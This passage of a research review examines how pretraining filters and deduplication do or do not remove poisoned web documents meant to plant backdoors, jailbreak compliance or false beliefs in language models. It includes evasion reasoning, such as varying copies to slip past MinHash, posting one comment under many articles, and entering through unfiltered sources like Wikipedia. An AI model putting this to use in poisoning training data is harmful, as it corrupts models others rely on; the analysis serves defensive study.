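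Some poisoned documents would score better than clean text on perplexity. A context extraction document repeats a request, and a language model predicts the copy easily, which lowers the document's perplexity. If the request has a perplexity of 20 and the copy has 1.2, the document scores √(20 × 1.2), or about 4.9. The repetition rules would catch this document where the perplexity filter could not, because far more than 10% of its characters would be in repeated runs.

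Developers have mostly stopped using perplexity filters because they produce slightly weaker models. In *DataComp-LM*, models with about 1 billion parameters scored 27.5 with heuristic rules alone, 29.0 with a perplexity filter added and 30.2 with the fastText classifier added instead. Ettinger and colleagues list no perplexity filter among the steps for Dolma 3. Developers who choose filters by test scores will tend to leave out the perplexity filter, which is the one most likely to stop a gibberish backdoor.

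### Poison that a classifier rejected

The clearest positive result comes from *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained a model on it, rather than to corrupt the model. The method teaches the model a secret response to a secret prompt, both made of random tokens, without putting that pair in the data.

To do this, they worked with gradients. The gradient of a text is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. They computed the gradient for the secret pair and searched for other sequences of tokens whose gradients pointed the same way:

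maximise cos(gradient of the secret pair, gradient of the poison)

The search started from random tokens and adjusted the probability of each token at each position over 200 rounds. With less than 0.005% of training tokens poisoned, models learned the secrets well enough for the owner to detect them with near certainty, and the models' scores on ordinary tests did not change significantly.

The search did not reward readable text, and the poisons it produced are incoherent, full of fragments such as "fulfil evolvedHop Walter". Bouaziz and colleagues ran an NVIDIA quality classifier on the poisons, and it labelled all of them low quality. The classifier is based on DeBERTa, a neural network that processes each word in context, so it can detect disorder that a fastText average would partly miss.

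They did not report the classifier's false-positive rate, which is the share of clean pages it also labels low quality, and the version presented at ICLR 2026 repeats the result without adding one. The result is still some evidence that the classifier can tell this poison from clean text. They made at least 32 different poisons for each secret, and a classifier that rejected 90% of all text at random would have a 0.9^32, or about 3%, chance of rejecting 32 in a row. So unless the classifier rejects nearly all text, it was responding to something in the poisons. Without the false-positive rate, it is unclear whether a developer who discarded every page labeled low quality would lose a tenth of the clean web or most of it. The size of that loss would determine whether anyone used the filter this way.

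Their second test is harder to interpret. They reported a perplexity of 8.6 ± 1.3 for the poisons, with a minimum of 6.2, and concluded that a perplexity filter could remove them. They again gave no figure for clean text. Taken literally, 8.6 means the scoring model gave a typical token about one chance in nine, which is about what a model of that size manages on ordinary prose. A filter that keeps predictable text would therefore keep these poisons. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold for gibberish much higher, at a perplexity of 100.

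Word salad should not be that predictable, so the number may not be a perplexity. It may instead be the average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The typical perplexity would then be e^8.6, or about 5,400, and the lowest e^6.2, or about 490, and the conclusion would follow. (The appendix probably contains at least one slip, since it also names the scoring model as Llama 3.2 8B, a size that Meta did not release in that series.) Alternatively, the poisons may repeat the same fragments so often that a model learns to predict them. Without a figure for clean text to compare it with, the number doesn't show whether perplexity filtering works against this attack.

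The classifier's result is still good evidence that a modern quality filter can reject unreadable poison. Bouaziz and colleagues said they had not tried to make their poison stealthy, but an attacker who wants to pass a filter would.

### The page that denied gravity

In contrast, the page with the gravity comment passed the quality filter in Graf and colleagues' experiment, which had a language model, GPT-4.1, reword comments to pass the Dolma 3 filters. The page fell under the topic of education and jobs, and its quality score was 0.00297, nearly 300 times that topic's threshold of about 0.0000100.

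Both numbers are small because the scale runs from 0 to 1 and most web pages don't resemble a chatbot's answers. The scores are easier to compare when converted back to the average word weight a. The page averaged −5.8, which is 5.7 above the threshold of −11.5. If the page was of average length, the comment made up about 5.5% of its words. For the comment alone to bring the page below the threshold, its words would have had to average about 100 (5.7/0.055) below the rest, whereas an entire page that just meets the threshold averages only 5.7 below this one.

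The example therefore shows that a comment has little effect on a page's score, but it is much weaker evidence of how the classifier scores a false claim. Almost all of the score comes from the host page, and Graf and colleagues do not give the page's score without the comment. The example is also a single illustration from the rewording experiment, so it can't represent comments in general. But the arithmetic would be much the same for any comment of that length, which may be why rewording made no significant difference.

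The same dilution would weaken a better classifier. Even a filter that identified the gravity comment as false with complete confidence would keep it if it averaged scores over the page, because several hundred words of acceptable text surround the comment. To remove it, a developer would have to score comments separately from the article.

### Poison that resembles the good examples

An attacker who controls a whole page could also imitate the filter's good examples. For DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 3, these are largely questions with helpful answers, and language models wrote many of the answers. A poisoned page in the same style might score higher than a clean page, which would put its relative survival at this stage above 1.

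The evidence that quality filters favor machine-written text is indirect. A fastText classifier gives higher scores to wording that is more common in its positive training examples than in its negative ones, and this should include phrases typical of a chatbot's explanations. *DataComp-LM* showed that selecting for this style produces better models, but it compared the models' test scores and did not measure how much the style itself raises a page's filter score. A language model supplied the ratings for FineWeb-Edu. It may have rated prose like its own more highly, but high ratings for machine-written pages could equally reflect their clear structure. Perplexity filters favor machine-written text more directly, because text that one language model generates is usually easy for another to predict.

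In Graf and colleagues' main simulation, the planted comments were question-and-answer pairs, and pages carrying them survived no better than pages with their original comments. This is only weak evidence against the idea that question-and-answer text scores higher, since a 37-word comment is too short to raise or lower a page's score much.

A direct test would be easy to run. Ettinger and colleagues have published the Dolma 3 classifier, so anyone could write the same true and false claims as articles, as questions and answers, and as chatbot replies, then compare the scores. The comparison would matter most for chat-style poison. Unless a developer has written a rule against chat labels, a page of Citroen recommendations laid out as a conversation will look much like WildChat, which the classifier learned to score highly. One exchange would be too short to pass the length rules, but an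 attacker could put ten on a page.

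## What toxicity and safety filters can catch

Toxicity and safety filters respond to a text's subject or wording, so they can remove a fluent page that passes every quality rule. They offer little protection against poisoned text that is polite, covers an ordinary subject and appears on an ordinary website.

### Words, sentences and sites

The makers of C4 deleted every page containing even one entry from a public list of obscene words, as Longpre, Yauney and colleagues explain in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023).

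*Dolma* (2024), the paper on the corpus behind the first OLMo models, describes a filter that removes toxic sentences and keeps the rest of the page. The Dolma team trained two fastText classifiers on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, one to identify hate and the other to identify "NSFW" content, such as obscenity. The team then deleted each sentence that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text. A threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9% and generally produced better models, but the team chose 0.4 because the lower threshold would have left too few tokens.

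Other filters block whole sites without checking the text of their pages. Meta's blocklists for Llama 3 covered adult sites and domains that Meta ranked as harmful under its own safety standards. Meta then counted dirty words to catch adult sites that the lists had missed. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million banned domains and a score for suspicious words in a page's address. The Falcon team chose not to filter on the text itself because word lists had removed too much legal and medical writing, and classifiers had removed too much writing from minorities.

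Filters handle planted comments differently. A quality classifier averages over the page, so it misses an odd comment under a long article, but a word list catches an obscene comment however long the article is. Under C4's rule, one obscene comment removes the whole page, so a vandal could post one to keep someone else's page out of a corpus. Dolma's classifiers would delete only the offending sentences. A site blocklist would miss a comment on a respectable newspaper's website.

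### Which poison would set them off

Of the four attacks Zhang and colleagues designed, only jailbreaking requires harmful text, because the model has to learn to comply with harmful requests. But harmful text isn't always offensive. In their example about poisoning a crowd, the assistant answers in a calm, helpful tone and the exchange contains no obscenities, so C4's list would probably miss it. A classifier trained on rude comments might flag the exchange for its violence, but the question is polite and doesn't look much like an insult. A document based on a request for a xenophobic speech, which they used when testing their models, should be easier to catch.

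A filter that deletes single sentences could also neutralize some of these documents. The trigger comes directly after the user's request, so deleting the request will probably delete the trigger too. The harmful answer may remain, but the model no longer learns from it to respond to the trigger.

These filters have almost nothing to detect in belief manipulation. Graf and colleagues wrote one planted text that recommends Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's for its milder side effects, in the tone of a health leaflet. A false height for Mont Blanc is just as inoffensive. A campaign to spread hatred of some group would be an exception, though an attacker could word even that politely.

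Context extraction documents repeat a user's request, so they are only as offensive as the request, and Zhang and colleagues chose harmless requests. Denial-of-service documents contain random characters, which would match a word list only by chance. A classifier with a threshold as low as 0.0004 might delete some of them because their scores may not be close enough to zero.

### The missing catch rate

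No published study appears to have measured how much pretraining poison a toxicity filter catches. Zhang and colleagues added their poison after the corpus had been cleaned. Graf and colleagues simulated a pipeline that included blocklists of web addresses but no toxicity classifier.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result. The team used 2,000 pairs of documents from an earlier jailbreaking attack on the training stage where models learn from people's preferences between answers. In each pair, the poisoned version replaces a brief refusal with a compliant answer. The team ran both versions through copies of three text pipelines, including C4's with its word list. Depending on the pipeline, the poisoned versions' survival rate ranged from 5.9 percentage points below that of the clean versions to 6.4 points above it.

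These figures cover whole pipelines, so they don't isolate the word list's effect. The pairing would also hide some of that effect, because both versions contain the same harmful request. If the list matched a word in the request, it would delete both versions, and the difference would be zero even though the filter had removed the poison. A better test would compare jailbreaking documents with harmless conversations of the same length and format.

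In the same paper, a filter removed junk by accident. The team generated nonsense pages from 19th-century scientific prose, imitating a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers. C4's word list rejected about half of them because they discussed sexual selection. It would presumably have done the same to the original prose.

### Wikipedia and other exempt sources

A filter offers no protection if developers don't apply it to the source the attacker uses. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the OLMo pipeline did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity. *Dolma* describes each source and shows how unevenly they were treated.

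| Source | Steps listed for removing offensive text |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Hate and NSFW classifiers applied to each sentence |
| C4 | The same classifiers, after C4's own filtering |
| Reddit | The same classifiers, plus the exclusion of 26,123 banned or adult communities and of posts marked "over 18" |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | None; pages of 25 words or fewer dropped for other reasons |
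| Academic papers | None; the team used an existing collection unchanged |

The exemption is understandable, since volunteers already police Wikipedia and a toxicity filter could damage articles about slurs or sexual health. But it makes protection depend on where the poison enters. Dolma's classifiers would screen a jailbreaking conversation posted as a blog comment, while no toxicity filter would examine the same conversation if an attacker put it into a Wikipedia article just before the dump reached it.

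### Misses and false alarms

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, provide the best evidence on how these filters treat ordinary web text. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now disclose less about harm filtering than they used to. The reports on Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, for example, had no mention of it that they could find. Outsiders therefore can't tell which harm filters, if any, an attacker's text would have to pass to enter these models' training data.

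They then tested seven filters to find out whether filtering removes some groups of people more than others. They used five samples of English pages from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, each with about 103,000 pages. In each sample, they located about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people and ran the filters on the sentences or documents containing them. The table gives the range across four groups, Western and post-colonial men and women.

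| Filter | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| C4's word list | 1.6–4.2% |
| Word list based on Hatebase, a database of hate speech | 0.4–0.9% |
| Perspective, an online toxicity-scoring service | 0.11–0.13% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3–0.9% |
| Profanity-check, a free classifier | 0.2–0.9% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 11.2–17.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | 33.1–44.6% |

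The toxicity classifiers removed very little, and they often disagreed about what to remove. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did. About 2,900 sentences were flagged by one classifier but not the other. If both were meant to detect the same thing, one of them was wrong about each of these sentences, but they may have learned different definitions of toxicity, as their names suggest. Nobody labelled the sentences by hand, so neither classifier's error rate can be calculated from the benchmark.

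Some false alarms are obvious without labels, such as "married to", which was one of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list. Women were the worst-affected group under all five harm filters, and C4's list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women compared with 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Making these filters stricter to catch more poison would probably also remove more harmless text about women.

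Older evidence on misses is similarly hard to interpret. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched C4 for one category of offensive words and found only 47 matches, so the word list had largely done its job. But a toxicity classifier still flagged 5.75% of documents. The researchers suggested that it might be detecting subtler offence that the list had missed. However, they counted a document as toxic if any one of its sentences was flagged. On a page of 35 sentences, a false-alarm rate f per sentence would flag a share of

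1 − (1 − f)^35

of perfectly clean pages. This reaches 5.75% when f is only 0.17%, or one sentence in about 600. The figure could therefore reflect real misses by the list, false alarms by the classifier, or both.

### Offensive text can score as high quality

Quality filters did not make up for weak toxicity filters in a test by Stranisci and Hardmeier, who counted how many of the sentences flagged by the harm filters survived two quality classifiers. Both classifiers slightly increased the share of flagged sentences in the text they kept. The one trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones, a ratio of 1.26. The one trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones, a ratio of 1.06. (The paper's text gives 93.5% instead of 90.5%, which would make the ratio 1.10.)

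Longpre and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, when they scored documents in C4 and the Pile, a corpus that mixes web text with books, papers and code. Highly toxic documents scored higher on quality than less toxic ones. Books partly explain this, because they are well edited but often contain swearing and sex.

They also trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. Quality filtering improved the models' results on most tasks but made them produce more toxic text. Toxicity filtering had the opposite effect. Removing the most toxic 39% of C4 lowered average scores on question-answering tests by 2.7%, whereas removing only the most toxic 2% had almost no effect.

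This seems to contradict the Dolma team's finding that stricter toxicity filtering produced better models. The results may differ because the Dolma team deleted sentences, while Longpre and colleagues deleted whole documents, including their inoffensive parts. Either way, developers have had reasons to filter lightly, since the Dolma team needed the tokens and others could expect stricter filtering to lower test scores.

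### A filter built for one known danger

Developers can filter much better when they know what they want to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a model from learning dual-use biology, meaning knowledge with legitimate uses that could also help someone make a biological weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They then flagged any training document containing two or more of these terms as suspicious. This simple text search cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents as not suspicious.

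A second stage reduced false alarms. The team trained a classifier on about 198,000 documents, including dangerous and harmless biology texts labelled by experts, and used it to review the documents the term list had flagged. The strong version of the filter skipped this review and deleted everything the list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak version used the classifier in the final phase and deleted only 4.96% of the documents there, so the classifier cleared nearly half of what the list had flagged.

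The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on dual-use biology questions without answer options, and showed no measurable loss of general ability. Someone who gets hold of a model can usually restore missing knowledge with a little extra training, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of it on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering didn't protect against a model that looks things up.

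This is strong evidence that filtering pretraining data can work, and such a filter would probably remove a jailbreaking document about pathogens whether or not an attacker had planted it. But O'Brien and colleagues had thousands of examples of what they wanted to remove, and a developer facing an unknown attack has none. Writing about pathogens also has its own vocabulary, whereas a planted recommendation of Citroen uses the same words as an honest one. An attacker would also try to avoid the filter, which the people who wrote those biology texts were not doing.

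A filter for a known subject can also miss more documents and still work. The few virology pages that survived evidently didn't teach the models enough to answer the test questions. About 250 documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, so a filter that caught 99% of poisoned pages could still fail if an attacker got 25,000 of them into the crawl. O'Brien and colleagues could also check their filtering with a public set of questions on the knowledge they had tried to remove. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no equivalent way to test whether the filter missed the poison.

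## Whether removing duplicates removes repeated poison

Deduplication doesn't depend on what a text is about, so it can remove poison that no developer thought to look for, if the attacker repeats it. It works very well against identical copies but much less well when the wording varies. Most current methods do almost nothing against the same short comment posted under many different articles.

### Identical copies

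The simplest method gives every page a hash, a short number computed from its text. Identical texts have the same hash, and changing one character almost always gives a different one. A program can therefore find identical pages by comparing hashes, and keep one copy of each. Ettinger and colleagues did this across the whole Olmo 3 pool after applying their heuristic filters, and it removed 66% of the documents.

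Suppose an attacker publishes the same poisoned page on 1,000 sites and every copy passes the earlier filters. Exact hashing keeps only one copy, or 0.1%. About a quarter of all pages survived Olmo 3's full deduplication stage, so the poisoned copies survive at about 0.004 times the overall rate. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the training data will not get them from 250 identical copies of one page.

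The same arithmetic favours an attacker who writes 1,000 different pages. If the crawler captures each page once, deduplication removes none of them, while three quarters of the other pages disappear. Relative survival at this stage is then about 4. (A poisoned page that stays online for years would lose its own repeat captures too, which brings the figure back towards 1.)

Exact-substring removal finds repeated passages inside pages that otherwise differ. It usually uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that starts there, which puts repeated passages next to each other. A common version deletes repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. Ettinger and colleagues looked for repeated passages of 500 bytes, or about 80 English words, mainly to remove boilerplate.

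### Near copies

Two copies of an article on different sites are rarely identical, because the date, the menu or a caption differs. Most pipelines find such pairs with MinHash, a method for estimating how much two texts overlap without comparing them directly.

A program first breaks each page into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n words. With n = 5, the first run contains words 1 to 5, the second words 2 to 6, and so on. The overlap between two pages is their Jaccard similarity J, the number of runs that occur in both divided by the number that occur in either:

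J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Computing this for every pair among billions of pages would take far too long. MinHash instead applies a hash function to every run on a page and keeps only the smallest result, the page's minimum. Each run found on either page is equally likely to produce the smallest result. The two pages have the same minimum only if that run occurs in both, which happens with probability J. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each page a list of minimums, called its signature.

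The program then cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and treats two pages as duplicates if all r numbers agree in at least one band. One band agrees with probability J^r, so all b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − J^r)^b, and

P(match) = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used five-word runs and 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8, targeting pages that are at least 75% similar. Hugging Face, whose researchers built FineWeb, compares this with the RefinedWeb corpus, which used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20. The table applies the formula to both. Its second column shows roughly what each similarity means if the pages are the same length and differ in scattered single words.

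| Jaccard similarity | Differing words per 100 | Match, FineWeb settings | Match, RefinedWeb settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0.1% | practically 0 |

Changing one word alters five runs, so similarity falls quickly. Two pages that differ in eight words out of a hundred would look like copies to a reader, but FineWeb's settings would match them only one time in twenty. RefinedWeb's settings need far more computation and have a sharper similarity cutoff, so they are even less likely to match loose copies.

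A large campaign is easier to catch than these figures suggest, because both teams link matches into clusters. Under the rule in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, if page A matches B in one band and B matches C in another, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C have little in common. If a thousand copies had a similarity of 0.5 to one another, each would match about 50 others on average, and most would probably end up in the same cluster. At a similarity of 0.3, each would match only about one other on average, and many would match none. An attacker who posts more copies therefore has to vary them more to avoid clustering.

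*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a pipeline that deliberately omits this step of linking matches, because common boilerplate could otherwise join enormous numbers of pages.

### Two pipelines and the copy they keep

*InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an older pipeline for a family of English and Chinese models. Its deduplication step computed 128 hashes on five-word runs, used a similarity threshold of 0.7, and ran before the safety and quality filters.

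The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a newer deduplication pipeline, built for Reflection's open-weight model. It compares documents within each source and across the whole mixture, in three stages. Exact hashing comes first, then MinHash selects pairs that might be near copies. The last stage counts the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other, and confirms the match if there are few enough. Documents that differ in eight words out of a hundred should look very similar by this count, but it can't catch pairs that MinHash missed. To save computation, Reflection skipped the full check for some highly repetitive clusters and removed pages by rank alone. That probably makes the pipeline stricter with mass-produced text.

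Whether deduplication removes poison can depend more on which copy a pipeline keeps than on how it finds duplicates. Suppose Common Crawl captured a 630-word article in 2019 and again in 2023, after an attacker had added a 37-word comment. The two versions have a similarity of about 0.94, so any of these systems would almost certainly match them and keep only one. Cai and colleagues aimed to keep the most recent version, here the poisoned one. Yang and colleagues check each new release of data against everything already processed and discard new pages that match old ones. Their system would keep the clean version if it processed the 2019 capture first.

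Penedo and colleagues kept one copy at random from each cluster. If ten newspapers in the same snapshot carry the same article and the attacker comments under one copy, the comment has about a one in ten chance of remaining. Reflection ranks copies by source and quality, so a comment would tend to remain if it was under the copy on the highest-ranked site.

### The same comment under a thousand articles

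Nearly all of these methods compare whole pages, and an attacker who posts one comment under many unrelated articles doesn't make those pages similar. Take two 630-word articles that have nothing in common except the same 37-word comment. Each page has 663 five-word runs, and the comment supplies the 33 that both contain:

J = 33 / (663 + 663 − 33) ≈ 0.026

With FineWeb's settings, the chance of a match is about one in 400 billion. Clustering doesn't help, because there are almost no matches to link. This fits Graf and colleagues' simulation, in which deduplication did not change how many planted comments survived.

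Exact-substring removal could catch the comment only if it is long enough. A 37-word comment has about 50 tokens, so an attacker could avoid the 50-token rule by cutting a few words. Olmo 3's 500-byte threshold would allow a comment twice as long.

Some older corpora were better protected against this. Penedo and colleagues list several earlier datasets that removed duplicates below the level of the page. CC-100 and Dolma compared paragraphs, and OSCAR compared single lines, so in all three an identical comment that formed its own paragraph would have remained in only one place. C4 compared windows of three lines. A one-line comment would usually have escaped removal because the lines around it differ from page to page.

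Reflection already uses a measure that would find such a comment, but uses it to keep test questions out of the training data. The Beam team breaks each question into 13-token runs and removes any training document that contains at least 30% of them. Because the percentage is based only on the question's runs, the length of the surrounding page doesn't affect it. A repeated comment would score 100% on every page that contained it. However, the method requires a list of texts to search for, which a developer doesn't have for an unknown attack.

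### Copies in different snapshots

A page that stays online can appear in many Common Crawl snapshots, and developers disagree about whether to remove the repeats. Penedo and colleagues first tried to deduplicate all 96 snapshots together. Working from newest to oldest, they removed from each snapshot whatever matched a newer one. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. To their surprise, a model trained on a sample of the result scored little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

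They looked for the reason in a snapshot from late 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept. They trained another on the 460 billion tokens it had removed, after deduplicating that text separately, which reduced it to 171 billion. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted passages, presumably because good pages stay online and people copy them, while much junk appears only once. The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. They suggested that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

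That experiment was about junk, but unique poisoned documents should also survive deduplication across snapshots, which removes good pages that recur and keeps odd pages that don't.

Deduplicating each snapshot separately leaves copies that recur across snapshots. A poisoned page that appears in 20 snapshots can enter the corpus 20 times, and the attacker only has to keep it online. Clean pages repeat too, so the poisoned share of the corpus does not necessarily rise, but the model trains on the poison more often. In a reply to a user's question, Hugging Face said that removing near copies across snapshots from FineWeb-Edu would leave about 200 billion tokens. The published version has 1.3 trillion, so an average passage in it occurs about six times.

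Hugging Face also said that a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller version performed no better or worse. The comparison was imperfect because the model trained on 350 billion tokens, which meant repeating much of the 200 billion. Still, the result gives developers little reason to keep these copies.

For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) removed identical pages across all 101 snapshots but looked for near copies only within each snapshot. A poisoned page whose text never changes would then leave one copy in the dataset. If the page shows the current date, or readers add comments, every capture has a different hash and could survive.

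Other recent teams do remove near copies across snapshots. *FLUX* reports that a pipeline which did so beat FineWeb on standard tests, with models of about 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The pipeline covered only two snapshots and also used different filters, so the result is weak evidence about removing near copies across 96 snapshots. The memory required has been another obstacle, but it is shrinking. Yang and colleagues say their system stores 128 bytes for each document, against about 6,500 for a standard index held in memory, and that they have run it on more than 30 billion documents. If more teams remove near copies across snapshots, attackers will gain less from keeping a page online and relatively more from writing many different pages.

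### What a model learns from altered copies

Varying the wording gets copies past deduplication, but this would help an attacker little if a model learned much less from varied copies than from identical ones. The best evidence comes from research into copyright traps. A trap is an invented passage that an author hides in their own work. If a model later assigns the passage an unusually high probability, the author has evidence that the developer trained on the work. A trap must be repeated many times to be detectable, and deduplication would remove identical copies.

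In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether altered traps still work. They used a language model to write 100 passages of 100 tokens each and inserted ten copies of each passage into one of 100 public-domain books. They left one copy unchanged and replaced a set number of tokens in each of the other nine with plausible alternatives generated by another model. They then trained CroissantLLM, an existing model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the books once.

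To measure memorisation, they compared the trained model's loss with a reference model's loss on each original passage and on 100 passages that had not been in the books. The result is an AUC, the probability that this comparison ranks a passage from the books as more familiar than one from outside. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Passages in each book | AUC |
|---|---|
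| One copy only | 0.59 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens changed in each | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, 8 tokens changed in each | 0.84 |
| Ten copies, 16 tokens changed in each | 0.78 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens changed in each | 0.68 |

Changing four tokens barely reduced memorisation of the traps. But the AUC of 0.87 comes from changes at random positions, which left at least two of the ten copies sharing an unbroken run of 61 tokens, on average. A rule that removes repeated passages of 50 tokens would usually find that run. When Shilov and colleagues spaced the four changes evenly, the longest shared run fell to 41 tokens and the AUC was 0.86. Evenly spaced changes could therefore get the traps past that rule too, with very little loss of memorisation.

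A fuller study followed two years later. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, repeated the experiment on four models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters, made by EleutherAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They also used a measure that is easier to interpret, the number of identical copies that one altered copy is worth:

value of an altered copy = identical copies needed for the same AUC / number of altered copies

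A value of 0.5 means that two altered copies have the same effect as one identical copy. The first two rows below give the range across the four models, and the rest give values for EleutherAI's GPT-Neo.

| Change to each 100-token copy | Value |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.13–0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted between 20-token chunks | 0.83 |
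| 10 random tokens inserted between 20-token chunks | 0.70 |
| Chunks shuffled so that 10% of token pairs swap order | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrased by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The paraphrases kept the meaning, but even the best of them scored much lower than copies with 10 tokens replaced. Paraphrases scored higher when they shared more four-token runs with the original. Copies with random replacements that spoiled the sense of 15 in every 100 tokens still scored 0.43. Shilov and colleagues concluded that this kind of memory depends mostly on shared wording and only slightly on shared meaning. They added that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

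Together with the MinHash formula, these values give a rough idea of what an attacker could gain. Suppose 1,000 pages each contain a 100-word passage and nothing else, with a tenth of the words replaced at random on each page. Two such pages differ in about 19 words, so their similarity is about 0.2 and FineWeb's settings would match them less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Nearly all of them would survive. If each is worth 0.6 of an identical copy, the model would memorise the passage as if it had read about 600 identical copies, whereas deduplication would have cut 1,000 identical copies to one. (The values come from sets of ten copies, so they may not hold for a thousand.)

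The traps contained no trigger, false claim or recommendation, so they were not attacks. The experiment measured whether a passage was familiar to a model, not whether the model would repeat it or act on it. The conditions also favoured memorisation. The inserted copies made up more than 1% of the text, and the models had finished their original training, so little other material could overwrite what they learned. Shilov and colleagues did not run the traps through quality filters. In both papers they warn that someone could use the technique to plant misinformation, and in the first they leave it to future work to test whether the result carries over.

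This finding probably applies best to attacks that depend on exact wording, such as making a model reproduce a slogan. Backdoors hardly need repeated wording. The documents that Souly and colleagues used share only the trigger, so deduplication would find nothing to remove. Belief manipulation is harder to judge. The low values for paraphrases measure memory for one particular wording, so they may not mean that rewording weakens this kind of attack. An attacker who wants a model to prefer Citroen doesn't care which words it learned the preference from. The preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted also carried over to new questions, which exact memory of a passage would not explain.

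### Near copies in cleaned corpora

Many altered copies of ordinary web text get through deduplication. In the 2024 paper, Shilov and colleagues examined 100-token passages that occur repeatedly in the Pile. Almost 30% of them also had at least one near copy with no more than four tokens changed. For 10% of them, the near copies outnumbered the exact ones. These figures are minimums, because the search covered only passages that themselves occurred at least twice.

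The later paper examined SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed about half of the original data by deleting near-duplicate documents. More than 700,000 passages still occurred at least 1,000 times each. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that occurred about 1,000 times and looked for near copies in a 5% sample of the corpus. From this they estimated that the average passage had about 4,000 near copies within 14 edits in the full corpus, in addition to its 1,000 exact copies, and more than 20,000 within 50 edits. Removing every repeated run of 50 tokens would have helped, but it would have left about 2,500 near copies within 20 edits.

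Shilov and colleagues chose these passages because they were very common, so the counts don't describe typical text. Many of the copies are also harmless, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow one template and change only the name and a few details. An attacker could use a template in the same way to make pages that have different names and figures but repeat the planted claim in nearly the same words.

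### When repetition raises a page's weight

Some developers remove duplicates and then put part of the repetition back, which is called rehydration. They record how many near copies each surviving page had and train on some pages several times, depending on that number. They do this because they expect people to tend to copy pages worth reading.

An earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues gave larger clusters larger weights. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages other than English, found that the most-copied pages were often of poor quality, and used its own quality filters to set the weights instead. For each cluster size, it measured the share of pages that the filters removed. The size with the lowest share got a weight of 10, sizes with above-average shares got a weight of 1, and the rest got weights in between. In French, the filters removed an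 above-average share of both unique pages and the most-copied pages, and most of the other languages checked had a similar pattern.

| Treatment | Unique page | Page with 50 copies | Page with 2,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 1 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Deduplication only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tang and colleagues' weights | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| *FineWeb2* weights | usually 1 | 1 to 10, depending on the language | usually 1 |

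Rehydration therefore restores only a small part of what an attacker loses to deduplication, but some repetition still increases a page's weight. Under the *FineWeb2* scheme, an attacker would do best to publish a moderate number of copies of each page, because very large clusters get no extra weight. The weight depends on the size of the cluster, not on the page itself, so a poisoned page that passes the filters gets the same weight as a good page with the same number of copies. The attacker may not need to make the copies, because *FineWeb2* compares pages across all 96 snapshots, and repeated captures of a page that stays online can be enough to form a cluster.

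If the favoured weight is 10, a model would train on each of 25 different poisoned pages ten times, for 250 exposures in total. It is unclear whether this would plant a backdoor as well as 250 different pages would. Clean pages with the same weight would also be repeated ten times, so rehydration raises the share of poison only if the poisoned pages get above-average weights. Developers still have a good reason to use rehydration, since *FineWeb2* reports that it generally improved the models' test scores.

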